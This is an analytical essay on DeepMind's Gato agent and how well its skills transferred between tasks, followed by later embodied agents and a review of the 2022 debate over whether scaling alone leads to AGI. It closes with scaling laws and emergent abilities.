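The robot had to put a red block on a blue one and ignore a green one, using shapes that were not in its training data. Gato succeeded 24.5% of the time with the first set of shapes and 66.5% with the fifth, compared with 23% and 66% for an earlier system trained only to stack blocks. Learning hundreds of other tasks had evidently not ruined Gato's stacking or clearly improved it.

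Gato's language was its weakest point. Reed and colleagues describe its chat as usually relevant but often "superficial or factually incorrect", even though they hand-picked the published examples. Its three captions for one photograph described people next to a big horse, a horse holding a piece of cloth, and two horses lying on their sides. A judge who relied on conversation would have rated Gato far below GPT-3, which wrote much better but had no training in moving a robot arm. Evidently, a system can have either fluency or a wide range of action without the other.

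### The evidence on scale

Reed and colleagues conclude that larger and more refined versions of Gato could become useful for many purposes. Their main evidence is that when they trained networks with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters on the same amount of data, the larger networks performed better on average.

The comparison used just three sizes of Gato, and the largest was only 15 times the smallest. More importantly, every task in it came from the training data. It shows that a bigger network can imitate more experts at once, but not that it would get better at tasks nobody had demonstrated.

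Another experiment came closer to testing that. The researchers fine-tuned each network (continued its training) on a few demonstrations of stacking unfamiliar shapes in simulation. The larger networks generally needed fewer demonstrations, and the smallest did clearly worse. Larger size therefore helped the networks adapt to a close variant of a familiar task.

In the paper's appendix, the researchers say they did not report Gato's loss on new data because it "did not correlate well" with scores on the held-out tasks. A small error in predicting an expert's action can put an agent in a situation the expert never faced, where its next errors may be larger. An agent's loss can therefore fall without its performance improving, which makes it harder to forecast from loss how well such agents will do.

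### Whether one task helped with another

To measure transfer, Reed and colleagues kept four tasks out of the training data and then fine-tuned the model on between 1 and 1,000 demonstrations of each. They used the 364-million-parameter version to save computation. They compared networks that had first trained on all the remaining data, only on data from the held-out task's environment, only on text and images, or on nothing.

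| Held-out task | Everything, compared with the same environment only | Text and images only, compared with no earlier training |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart (Control Suite) | Better | No benefit |
| Assembling an object with a simulated arm (Meta-World) | Slightly better | Worse |
| Collecting apples in the right order (DeepMind Lab) | No difference | Better |
| Boxing (Atari) | Both worse than no earlier training | Worse |

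In the apple task, training on the same environment brought the network close to the maximum score, so other data could add little. Captioned images did help there, perhaps because the rooms look fairly natural. Boxing is the most damaging result for the idea of a general agent, because even training on other Atari games did not help. Reed and colleagues suspect that the game looks too different from the rest of the data. They also cite earlier work that found transfer between Atari games difficult because the games differ in appearance, controls and strategy.

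In a further test on simulated block stacking, the network trained only on stacking learned new shapes best, ahead of the one trained on everything. A network trained only on the Control Suite also beat the one trained on everything when it had many demonstrations to learn from.

A large language model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters, but it was not clear that Gato could. In early tests on new environments, it performed about as well without a demonstration as with one. Reed and colleagues attribute this to Gato's short context, which often held only a fragment of the demonstration. Gato needed further training to learn new tasks.

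Gato's best result of this kind came from the real robot arm. Every stacking example in its training put red on blue, and the new task was to put blue on green. People spent 2 hours and 45 minutes controlling the arm to record 500 demonstrations, and the researchers added some simulated ones. After fine-tuning, Gato succeeded 60% of the time. A network that learned the task from scratch succeeded once in 200 attempts, or 0.5%.

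That difference is far too large to be chance, and it shows that earlier training can make a new task much easier to learn. But Gato had already seen thousands of recordings of the same arm stacking other blocks, so the experiment can't show whether training on Atari, captions or conversation also helped. The simulated stacking test suggests that it may not have.

### More robots instead of more kinds of task

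DeepMind's closest successor to Gato was *RoboCat* (Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues, 2023). It had the same architecture and size as Gato but was trained only on robot arm tasks, in simulation and in the laboratory. Its prompt contained a picture of the finished task instead of a demonstration. Unlike Gato, it also learned to predict parts of future images.

RoboCat did show transfer. The researchers trained a second network of the same size, RoboCat-lim, on only a subset of the building tasks. The more widely trained RoboCat did better on those tasks than RoboCat-lim. It also learned more easily to put fruit into a bowl, having already been trained to lift fruit and vegetables.

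A comparison with Gato also suggests that related experience matters most. After fine-tuning on the same 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, RoboCat-lim reached 88% and Gato 60%. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the two networks processed images differently and Gato had not trained on these shapes before. Transfer adds little when a network has plenty of examples of the exact task. On the standard stacking benchmark, where both could train on the test shapes, RoboCat averaged 80% and Gato 78%.

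RoboCat needed demonstrations from an unfamiliar arm before it could control the arm. It had been trained only on arms with simple grippers. With 1,000 demonstrations from an arm with a three-fingered hand, it lifted a gear 86% of the time.

*Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) extended this idea beyond one company. They pooled 60 datasets from 34 laboratories, with more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot, and trained two models on data from nine of the robot arms. Both models outperformed models trained on data from a single set-up, so data from one robot improved performance on another. This happened even though the researchers had aligned the robots' commands only roughly, and the same output could produce very different motions on different machines.

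One of the two models, RT-1-X, is a Transformer designed for robots, so it is related to Gato. The other, RT-2-X, starts from a network already trained on images and text and learns to output robot commands as if they were another language. Later work mostly followed the second approach.

Transfer between bodies does not depend on either recipe. In *Making Universal Policies Universal*, Hoepner, Kuric and van Hoof (2025) studied simple agents in BabyAI's grid world that could make different moves. For instance, only some could step diagonally. A shared network planned what an agent should see next, and a small network for each agent chose the move to get there. Pooling the agents' data raised the share of completed tasks by up to 42.2% compared with training on one agent's data. But all the agents acted in the same small world, so the result is only weak evidence about transfer from games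 to robots.

### Starting from a model that already knows the world

The web is full of text and pictures, but nobody has a comparable collection of robot camera images paired with the motor commands sent at each moment. Reed and colleagues acknowledged this shortage of robotics data and hoped that agents might learn from online video. Another approach is to start from a model pre-trained on language and images.

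Szot, Mazoure and colleagues took this route in *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024), which introduced their Generalist Embodied Agent (GEA). They started from LLaVA-OneVision, an openly available model of text and images, and trained it on 2.2 million recordings of robots, games, navigation and phone use. They then added reinforcement learning in simulators, so that GEA, unlike Gato, could learn from its own successes and failures.

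They also ran the comparison that Gato's results most needed. Using a small version of the model, they varied both the training tasks and the parts that started out pre-trained. Higher scores are better:

| Training | Picking up objects | Table-top robot arm | Video games | Phone control | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, fully pre-trained | 57.0 | 48.0 | 24.5 | 50.5 | 84.7 |
| One domain only, fully pre-trained | 54.5 | 35.5 | 23.7 | 48.9 | 82.1 |
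| All tasks, only vision pre-trained | 34.5 | 13.0 | 24.5 | 28.3 | 70.6 |
| All tasks, only language pre-trained | 9.5 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 26.4 | 49.4 |
| All tasks, nothing pre-trained | 9.0 | 0.0 | 7.4 | 14.1 | 44.4 |

In all five comparisons, training on all the data produced better results than training on one domain, so there was measurable transfer across tasks. But the tests used only about 200 attempts per benchmark, so differences of two or three points could easily be chance. The only large gain, 12.5 points, was on the table-top robot arm, where the other training data were most similar.

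Pre-training made a much bigger difference. Without it, the table-top arm never succeeded. The bottom row comes closest to Gato's recipe, but it is not a fair test of that recipe at full scale because these networks had far less data on actions than Gato did. Pre-trained vision helped more than pre-trained language in every column, so the advantage of starting from a "language model" came largely from the part that processes images.

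Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises by trial and error, helped only on the tasks where the researchers applied it. In the full-sized model, the success rate rose from 60.5% to 82.5% at picking up objects and from 15.5% to 50% at planning household tasks. The average across the other tasks barely changed, from 69.5 to 70.5, and the score on one of them, Atari, fell from 40.3 to 32.7.

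Training on very different tasks can still hurt a pre-trained model's performance. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *OmniActor*, combined data from operating computer screens with data from robot arms and found that performance dropped. During training, the two kinds of data produced similar updates to the network's early layers but different updates to its later ones. This may be because both tasks require understanding an image and an instruction, but a mouse click has little in common with a wrist movement. The researchers let the two kinds of task share the early layers and gave each its own later layers. The combined agent then outperformed agents trained on only one kind of data. This is transfer, but it required giving up Gato's principle that one set of parameters does everything, and the kind of task has to be identified in advance.

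Google DeepMind's game-playing agents also moved to a pre-trained model. SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, uses Gemini to follow instructions in 3D video games. It did better than its predecessor in games that neither had trained on, but it also had a different underlying model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training on many games. The company's 2024 tests of the first SIMA are better evidence of transfer, because an agent trained on several games outperformed agents trained on one game each.

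The company's robots use Gemini as well. In its November 2026 announcement of Gemini Robotics 2.5, Google DeepMind reported that a humanoid robot running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This is a large advance on Gato's work with plastic blocks, but a success rate on one job does not measure transfer. To measure transfer, the company would have to compare the model with one trained only on car parts.

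A success rate also doesn't show how much work people did to make the robot succeed. Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026), in *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, point out that two systems can reach the same score after very different amounts of engineering. Even if a model's plan to lift a cup is right, a hand with a different number of fingers needs a different grip. Someone may also have to calibrate the controls, adjust the force and decide how the robot should recover if it drops the cup. Domae and colleagues sorted 21 robot systems and groups of methods by the main work that remained on a new robot. None had got far enough for safe stopping and recovery to be the main remaining problem. They consider it an open question how much of this work larger models and more data can remove.

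The latest test differed most from Gato's approach. In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*). The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks. Gato needed recordings of an expert for each control task it learned, while Astra is a general model that OpenAI did not build specifically for robots. Its success suggests that abilities from other training can carry over to controlling a body. But the test did not include a version of Astra without that other training, and outsiders don't know how much robot or game data OpenAI used, so nobody can yet say how much those abilities contributed.

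## The scaling-only view and its versions

On 13 May 2022 Tristan Greene, an editor at the technology site The Next Web, argued in his column *DeepMind's astounding new 'Gato' AI makes me fear humans will never achieve AGI* (2022) that Gato was not even a glance in the right direction. Nando de Freitas replied on Twitter the next day: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" The rest of his thread, which The Next Web reprinted, is more careful than its first line.

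### What de Freitas wrote

De Freitas wanted models that were "bigger, safer, compute efficient, faster at sampling", with smarter memory and more modalities (kinds of input and output, such as images and sound). He also listed "INNOVATIVE DATA" and learning from both recordings and live experience. Solving "these scaling challenges", he wrote, is what will deliver AGI. His example of useful research was S4, a network design for very long sequences that doesn't use the Transformer's attention mechanism, so his idea of scaling left room for replacing the Transformer.

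De Freitas wrote that research on memory was needed, but "Philosophy about symbols isn't." He was taking a side in an old dispute about whether AI needs built-in machinery for handling symbols by explicit rules, as algebra and logic do. He thought big networks could learn to create and manipulate symbols without it.

Cuthbertson's *'The Game is Over'* (2022) reports that de Freitas replied "Far still" when another researcher asked how far Gato was from passing a real Turing test. He evidently thought the field knew which problems remained but hadn't solved them. Reed and colleagues claim less in the Gato paper, where they promise only "a useful general-purpose agent" and don't predict AGI.

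The headline on Cuthbertson's article nevertheless attributed one employee's opinion to the company, stating that DeepMind "says it is on verge of achieving human-level AI". Murray Shanahan, also at DeepMind, was much less sure. The Decoder's *Deepmind: Is "Gato" a precursor for general artificial intelligence?* quotes him as writing "Maybe scaling is enough. Maybe." He saw little in Gato to suggest that scaling was enough.

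### Four theses about scale

People who say that scale is what matters can mean at least four different things:

| Thesis | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| **A. Size alone:** more parameters, data and compute will produce AGI with nothing else changed. | An ability that AGI needs stops improving as models of the same design grow. |
| **B. Size plus engineering:** one large network will get there with better memory, data and efficiency. | AGI needs something that no such improvement supplies, such as built-in rules for symbols. |
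| **C. The bitter lesson:** in the long run, general methods that can use more compute beat methods built on human knowledge. | Hand-built methods stay ahead in important areas of AI however cheap compute becomes. |
| **D. Compute first:** compute is the main driver of progress, but more of it is not enough. | Most progress comes from better methods at a fixed amount of compute, or compute turns out to be enough after all. |

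**Size alone.** The pseudonymous writer Gwern came close to this thesis in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written after OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2, but much the same design. Gwern had expected the gains from size to shrink once models reached about 100 billion parameters, but they didn't. GPT-3 could also pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, without being designed to. Gwern hypothesizes that intelligence is just "simple neural units & learning algorithms applied to diverse experiences" on a huge scale.

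His explanation is that networks learn the solution that takes the least room to store. A network that sees a few hundred sums can memorize them. But there are 810,000 ways to add one three-digit number to another, and storing them all takes far more room than storing the rule for addition. With enough varied data, the rule becomes the most compact way to predict the answers. This is a good reason to expect some general abilities to appear with scale, but it doesn't establish how much data or compute a particular ability needs.

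Even Gwern did not hold this thesis strictly. He called GPT-3's design obsolete and its training data impoverished, and thought text prediction was a big part of AGI but "Not the whole picture". Goedecke's *Overtraining as the path to human-like AI* describes Gwern's more recent theory of why language models lack truly flexible intelligence and how different training might supply it. 12 Grams of Carbon's *The Final "Ilya's Papers to Carmack" Paper* describes Ilya Sutskever, whom de Freitas's thread endorses, as a leading voice for the scaling hypothesis. But by 2025 Sutskever was complaining about how badly models generalize. Critics attack the view that size alone is enough much more often than anyone defends it.

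De Freitas's version is that size plus engineering will produce general intelligence. Its weakness is that "engineering" can mean almost anything. If someone found a way for a network to keep learning throughout its life, de Freitas could call it smarter memory, while his critics could call it the missing idea. His thesis is testable mainly because it rules out the need for hand-built symbolic systems. It would be wrong if the first AGI depended on such a system and large networks could not replace it.

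In a 2019 essay, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, described a pattern in the history of AI that he called **the bitter lesson**. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first. Then computers get cheaper, and a general method based on search or learning overtakes it, as happened in chess and Go. In an invented example, a hand-built program starts out twice as good as a general one but never improves, while the general one gets 10% better each time its compute doubles. The general program takes the lead at the eighth doubling. De Freitas called the lesson sweet rather than bitter.

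Sutton's lesson does not imply that present methods are general enough for AGI. If a new method replaced the Transformer because it made better use of compute, that would support Sutton's lesson but count against the "size alone" view.

**Compute first.** Beren (2026) is near this position in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, writing that it is obviously true "at some level" that bigger models with more compute get better, but that it is not that easy. This is the least dramatic of the four theses, but it is open to challenge because Anthropic's chief science officer now credits most of the recent progress to better algorithms.

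### Greene's games console

Greene compared Gato to a games console that stores 600 games, rather than to a single game with 600 ways to play it. He thought a general intelligence could learn new things without prior training, and that neither Gato nor GPT-3 could do this.

The comparison to a game console fits much of what Gato did. Gato learned each game by copying a separate expert, and its training on other tasks did not help it learn the game Boxing. But storing one game on a console doesn't help it run another, whereas Gato's earlier training made it far better at stacking blue blocks on green ones.

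Defenders of scaling replied that Gato was tiny. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *DeepMind's generalist AI, Gato* argued that even at this size the old problems of transfer had "already largely vanished". That was an overstatement, given the boxing result. Gwern made a better argument based on experiments with computer-generated game levels. Agents trained on hundreds of levels learned each one individually and got worse at others, but agents trained on thousands began to cope with levels they had never seen. A network might therefore resemble a console until it has seen enough variety. However, those levels were variations on the same game, and Atari and conversation have much less in common.

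By Greene's test, AI has advanced since Gato. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of the unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games while playing them, which a game console cannot do. But Astra differs from Gato in much more than size, so its success is better evidence for scaling combined with engineering than for scaling alone.

Greene wrote in The Next Web that Gato made him fear AGI was decades, perhaps centuries, further away. A few weeks later, in *The Long, Uncertain Road to Artificial General Intelligence*, Greene (2022) estimated that AGI would arrive "around the early-to-mid 2100s", after an entirely new approach to machine learning emerged.

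### Marcus's "Alt Intelligence"

Gary Marcus replied to the thread on the day he read it. Marcus, in *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, complains that AI researchers have stopped trying to learn from human intelligence and use huge amounts of data as a substitute for it. He calls this "Alt Intelligence", and the belief that scale will complete it "Scaling-Uber-Alles", though he admits that the second name is not entirely fair to de Freitas. His argument runs:

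1. The largest models still make errors that reveal a lack of comprehension. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, for example, could not reliably draw a red cube on top of a blue cube.
2. These are the same kinds of error that critics of neural networks described in 1988, and models have grown enormously since then.
3. Success on some problems does not guarantee that the same strategy will solve the rest.
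4. So the field probably needs new ideas, including some from the study of how people reason and learn language.

The third step is right, and it is also Marcus's answer to Sutton, whom he considers "only half right". Marcus points out that browsers and spreadsheets still run on hand-written rules. This is true but a weak objection, because people already know exactly what a spreadsheet should do, while Sutton was writing about problems such as vision, where nobody can write the rules down.

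The second step is the weak one, because the kinds of error may have stayed the same while their frequency fell. If the frequency keeps falling, the conclusion doesn't follow. Marcus and Scott Alexander went on to argue about this.

Other critics doubted that training data could ever cover enough topics. GPT-3 had written an article about the United Methodist Church that got basic facts wrong. Loukides (2022), in *Closer to AGI?*, asked how much more text a model would need to learn that the church's general conference meets every four years. He suspected that accuracy on every topic might take a million specialized datasets. Models can now look up such facts with search tools, which solved much of this problem without the extra datasets. This again favours engineering over size.

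*Scaling False Peaks* (Henney, 2022) argues more broadly that growth usually demands reorganization. A small business can run on spreadsheets, but nobody could run Amazon on bigger ones. Henney also took Gato's small size as a hint that progress lay in doing more with less. But Gato is a poor example, because it was kept small only so that it could run fast enough to control the robot arm.

### LeCun's missing concepts

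Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, posted his reply on 17 May, and Choe (2022), in *AGI vs. Human-Level AI*, reproduces it. LeCun denies that there is any such thing as AGI, since even humans are specialized, and prefers the term "human-level AI". He says that scaling is "necessary but not sufficient" because some fundamental concepts are missing. Nobody knows how many, so nobody can predict how long human-level AI will take. He thinks machines need new ways to:

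- learn how the world works by watching it, as babies do;
- predict the effects of their own actions, including long sequences of them;
- cope with the fact that the world is not completely predictable;
- plan at several levels, as a traveller decides which train to catch before thinking about how to get to the station.

LeCun and de Freitas disagreed less than they seemed to. LeCun wanted all of this to work with gradient-based learning, the usual way of training neural networks, so he wasn't proposing a return to hand-written rules. He also thought some of the concepts might be "around the corner", and de Freitas could have counted several of them as work on memory, modalities and data. They disagreed about whether the remaining work was engineering or required new discoveries.

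Agents now plan and carry out tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that planning required a new kind of learning. But they do much of this planning in text, while LeCun wanted machines to plan with abstract representations of the world. His point about babies is better supported, since models still need vastly more data than children do. *What does Yann LeCun think about AGI?* summarizes a later talk in which he still argued that language models will not scale to AGI.

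### Alexander and Marcus on whether size fixes errors

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander described a cycle in which a new model appears, Marcus shows that it fails at something simple, and a bigger model then succeeds. In *My Bet*, he tested this by giving a newer version of GPT-3 the questions Marcus had used against earlier models. It got between five and seven right out of nine that GPT-2 had failed, and he gave it 4.5 out of six on a set that the original GPT-3 had failed.

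In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus reports a good objection from his collaborator Ernest Davis. Alexander retested only the failures, so he could not have noticed if the new model had got worse at anything. Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions correctly half the time, at random. It will fail about 50. When asked those 50 again, it will get about 25 right and seem to have improved, though it hasn't changed. Davis ran the full set of questions and found a much smaller gain. Marcus also identifies the newer version as InstructGPT, which had extra post-training, so even if the errors were fixed, the test couldn't show that size had fixed them.

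Marcus's main reply was that specific errors had gone away but the general problem, a lack of "cognitive models of the world", had not. He offered a bet that with unrestricted access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find lots of reasoning failures within a day. Alexander declined, because he also expected them to succeed. A bet on which both sides agree can't settle anything between them. He published five predictions instead:

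| Prediction | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2030, a language model will be significantly better than those of 2022, by Marcus's own admission. | 97% |
| By 2030, one will make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning. | 66% |
| The first system that most people call AGI will descend from the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3. | 90% |
| It will also do without a deliberately added symbolic system of the kind Marcus favours. | 66% |
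| It will also need no further paradigm shift, beyond basics such as sensors and longer inputs. | 40% |

Each of the last two predictions includes the one before it, so Alexander was giving a 50% chance to AGI that descends from deep learning but involves at least one more paradigm shift. He defended the possibility that scaling is enough, but thought it somewhat more likely than not that it isn't. The first prediction has clearly come true, the second is still arguable, and the others can't be judged until most people agree that AGI exists.

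### The picture bet

Alexander made a $100 bet with a reader called Vitor. Vitor thought that DALL-E 2 muddled its pictures because it lacked a model of the world, and that truly fixing this would be about as hard as building AGI. They agreed on five prompts, including an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick and a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, an image generator could get three of the five right in every detail, with ten attempts at each.

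Alexander, in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, declared victory in September 2022. His readers objected, and evaluators from the data-labelling company Surge AI agreed with them. Alexander, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, gives the full record:

| Date | Model | Prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 3 according to Alexander, 1 according to Surge AI |
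| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 according to Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Google's Imagen 3 | 3 according to Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 according to Alexander |

Gwern, the agreed judge, confirmed that Alexander had won, though the win came later than optimists had expected. The community forecast in Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) was 90%, but no image model won the bet in 2023.

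The result counts against Vitor's view that the muddled pictures revealed a problem nearly as hard as AGI itself. It is weaker evidence about the effect of model size, because GPT-4o generates images differently from DALL-E 2. The bet was about whether ordinary progress, including new designs, would fix the errors.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus concedes the bet but denies that GPT-4o had mastered compositionality, the ability to build a whole correctly out of its parts. The prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them. He asked for new scenes, such as a line-up that included a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and GPT-4o failed four times in a row. Alexander had also found a harder prompt that GPT-4o couldn't handle. Marcus is right that five familiar prompts can't establish a general ability. But he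 also cited poor scores on ARC-AGI-2 as evidence of the same weakness, and the best models have since come close to full marks on that test.

Marcus predicts that such failures will still be easy to find at the end of 2027. He has a separate bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that ends at the same time. According to a comment on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, the bet's terms mention a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay and a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is surely a discovery of that calibre, although there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics.

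A commenter in the same discussion, apparently Marcus himself, says his main claim in 2022 was that "pure scaling of training data" would not solve hallucinations and reasoning. On that reading, his target was "size alone". His opponents point to reasoning models, which *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* describes as language models with "a bunch of extra reinforcement learning". Both sides can be right, because reinforcement learning goes beyond pure scaling but falls far short of the fundamental rethink Marcus called for.

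### Aaronson and Pinker

The same month, Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debated whether larger versions of GPT-3 could do all of people's intellectual work. In Aaronson's *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Pinker separates the question of whether people think as GPT-3 does from the question of whether bigger models are the way to build better AI. Critics often treat the two as one. Pinker answers no to the first, partly because GPT-3 needed about 10,000 years' worth of continuous speech and a child needs about three. That doesn't settle the second question, because AI might work differently from people, as an aeroplane flies differently from a bird.

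Pinker doubted that larger models would stop blundering, because he thought their enormous training sets at best made up for the lack of a world model. He also said that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write legal briefs, except to show how well it could fake them, but people now use its successors for both tasks.

Aaronson asked Pinker to imagine an AI that says whatever Einstein would say, but thinks a thousand times faster. Pinker replied that speed hardly helps when the number of possible theories grows exponentially. If every extra bit of complexity doubles the number of theories, a thousandfold speed-up lets a blind search handle only about ten more bits. Aaronson answered that the search wouldn't be blind, because he had already assumed Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts. Pinker's better point was that scientists also have to wait for the results of experiments, such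 as clinical trials, and thinking faster doesn't shorten that wait.

Aaronson had expected the argument to become much clearer by the end of the decade, as people found out whether scaled and "tweaked" language models could reject absurd premises, represent the outside world or produce original proofs. The models produced original proofs more than three years before that date. AI has since had its most spectacular results in mathematics, where progress doesn't depend on waiting for experiments. Aaronson also noticed that Marcus and Alexander had given fairly similar probabilities despite their different rhetoric.

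## From lower prediction error to general ability

The case for scaling does not depend on Gato or any other single system. It starts from a regularity in how language models learn:

- **P1.** Prediction error falls predictably as parameters, data and compute grow.
- **P2.** Lower error brings broader ability.
- **P3.** Scale can keep growing for long enough.
- **P4.** No ability that AGI needs lies outside what this process can learn.
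- **C.** So scaling will reach AGI.

The conclusion needs all four premises. Someone who gives each one an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should give the whole chain 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

### P1: error falls predictably

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained Transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss followed a power law. When neither data nor compute was the limit, doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95. The loss followed similar rules for data and compute, while the network's depth and width hardly mattered. They saw no sign of the trend ending, but noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

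Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula that includes the flattening:

L(N, D) = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

- L is the loss, the average penalty per token.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the floor, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. Nobody can be sure whether "My favourite colour is" will continue with "blue" or "green".
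- A ÷ N^α is the extra loss that comes from the network's limited size.
- B ÷ D^β is the extra loss that comes from limited training on a limited amount of text.

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The calculations here use the less rounded values in the paper's source files (E = 1.6934, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849), because rounding β noticeably distorts the results.

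Take Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their conclusions, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.693 + 0.085 + 0.142, or about 1.92. Making both the model and the data ten times larger multiplies the size term by 0.46 and the data term by 0.52. The loss becomes 1.693 + 0.039 + 0.074, or about 1.81. Since compute is roughly six operations per parameter per token, this step costs 100 times as much compute. The table repeats it twice more and adds the results of a later re-fit:

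| Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Loss, original constants | Loss, re-fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 6 × 10²³ | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 6 × 10²⁵ | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 6 × 10²⁷ | 1.75 | 1.85 |
| 70 trillion | 1,400 trillion | 6 × 10²⁹ | 1.72 | 1.83 |

With the original constants, each 100-fold increase in compute lowers the loss by about half as much as the previous one. The first increase raises the typical probability that the model gives to the actual next token from 14.6% to 16.4%. Even at the loss floor, that probability would be only 18.4%.

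The re-fit comes from Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of dots in one of the original paper's charts. They found that the published constants fitted these points badly and implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself used 20. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed that this happened because the fitting program had stopped too early. The re-fit is consistent with 20 tokens per parameter but puts the floor at 1.82. The original formula falls below 1.82 after a single tenfold step, so the floor's exact position is uncertain.

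The floor on prediction error does not limit how intelligent a predictor can be. To reach it, a predictor would have to predict everything predictable in text, including the last line of a long calculation, which no human could do.

P1 is the best supported of the four premises, but only within the range researchers have measured. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats a scaling law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem, because different ranges can have different slopes. Hoffmann and colleagues also noticed a slight bend in their data.

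### P2: lower error brings broader ability

A fall in loss from 1.92 to 1.81 can reflect large gains in particular skills, because the loss is an average over all tokens and few of them test any one skill. Suppose that one token in 1,000 completes a calculation, and that a larger model gives the right token a probability of 90% where a smaller one gave it 10%. The loss on those tokens falls from 2.30 to 0.11. The average loss falls by only 0.002, although the model has gone from bad to good at arithmetic. About 50 improvements of that size would add up to the fall from 1.92 to 1.81.

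DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but much less training text. The original formula gives a loss of 1.92 for Chinchilla and 1.97 for Gopher. Despite this small difference, Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, more than seven points above Gopher.

The same arithmetic weakens P2. A fall of 0.11 in the loss could come from 50 new skills, or from slightly better guesses at surnames and punctuation across billions of sentences. Supporting P2 therefore requires evidence about which abilities improve as the loss falls.

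### Abilities that appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. As scale increases, scores stay near chance and then climb steeply. Arithmetic is the classic example. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), reported a significant jump in arithmetic performance between its models with 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, and the larger model could reliably add and subtract two-digit numbers. Wei and colleagues list dozens of other cases, including the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, on which models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing.

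If abilities can emerge without warning as models grow, a model's failure today is poor evidence that a larger one will fail. For the same reason, nobody could promise that a particular missing ability will appear in a model anyone can afford to train.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the jumps mostly come from how researchers keep score. If an answer has five digits and the model gets each one right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability of roughly p⁵. In this invented example, the loss on each digit halves whenever the model grows tenfold:

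| Parameters | Loss per digit | Each digit right | Whole answer right | Average wrong digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.6 | 20% | 0.03% | 4.0 |
| 1 billion | 0.8 | 45% | 2% | 2.8 |
| 10 billion | 0.4 | 67% | 14% | 1.6 |
| 100 billion | 0.2 | 82% | 37% | 0.9 |
| 1 trillion | 0.1 | 90% | 61% | 0.5 |

When only fully correct answers count, the two smallest models score almost zero, and scores then climb rapidly as the models get larger. Counting wrong digits in the same models' answers shows steady progress from the smallest model up. A short test makes the jump look sharper, because the smallest model would almost certainly score zero on 100 questions.

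Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. The jump disappeared when they scored answers by the number of wrong digits, and with larger tests they found that even the small models did better than chance. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two ways of scoring, neither of which gives partial credit.

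Their explanation does not cover everything. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on MMLU by the probability they gave to the right option, which changes smoothly. Performance still began to rise only once the loss fell below a certain level. Partial credit can also measure the wrong thing. If a sum comes to 9,843 and the model answers 1,843, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 8,000. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that partial-credit scores on a word-unscrambling task correlated poorly with accuracy.

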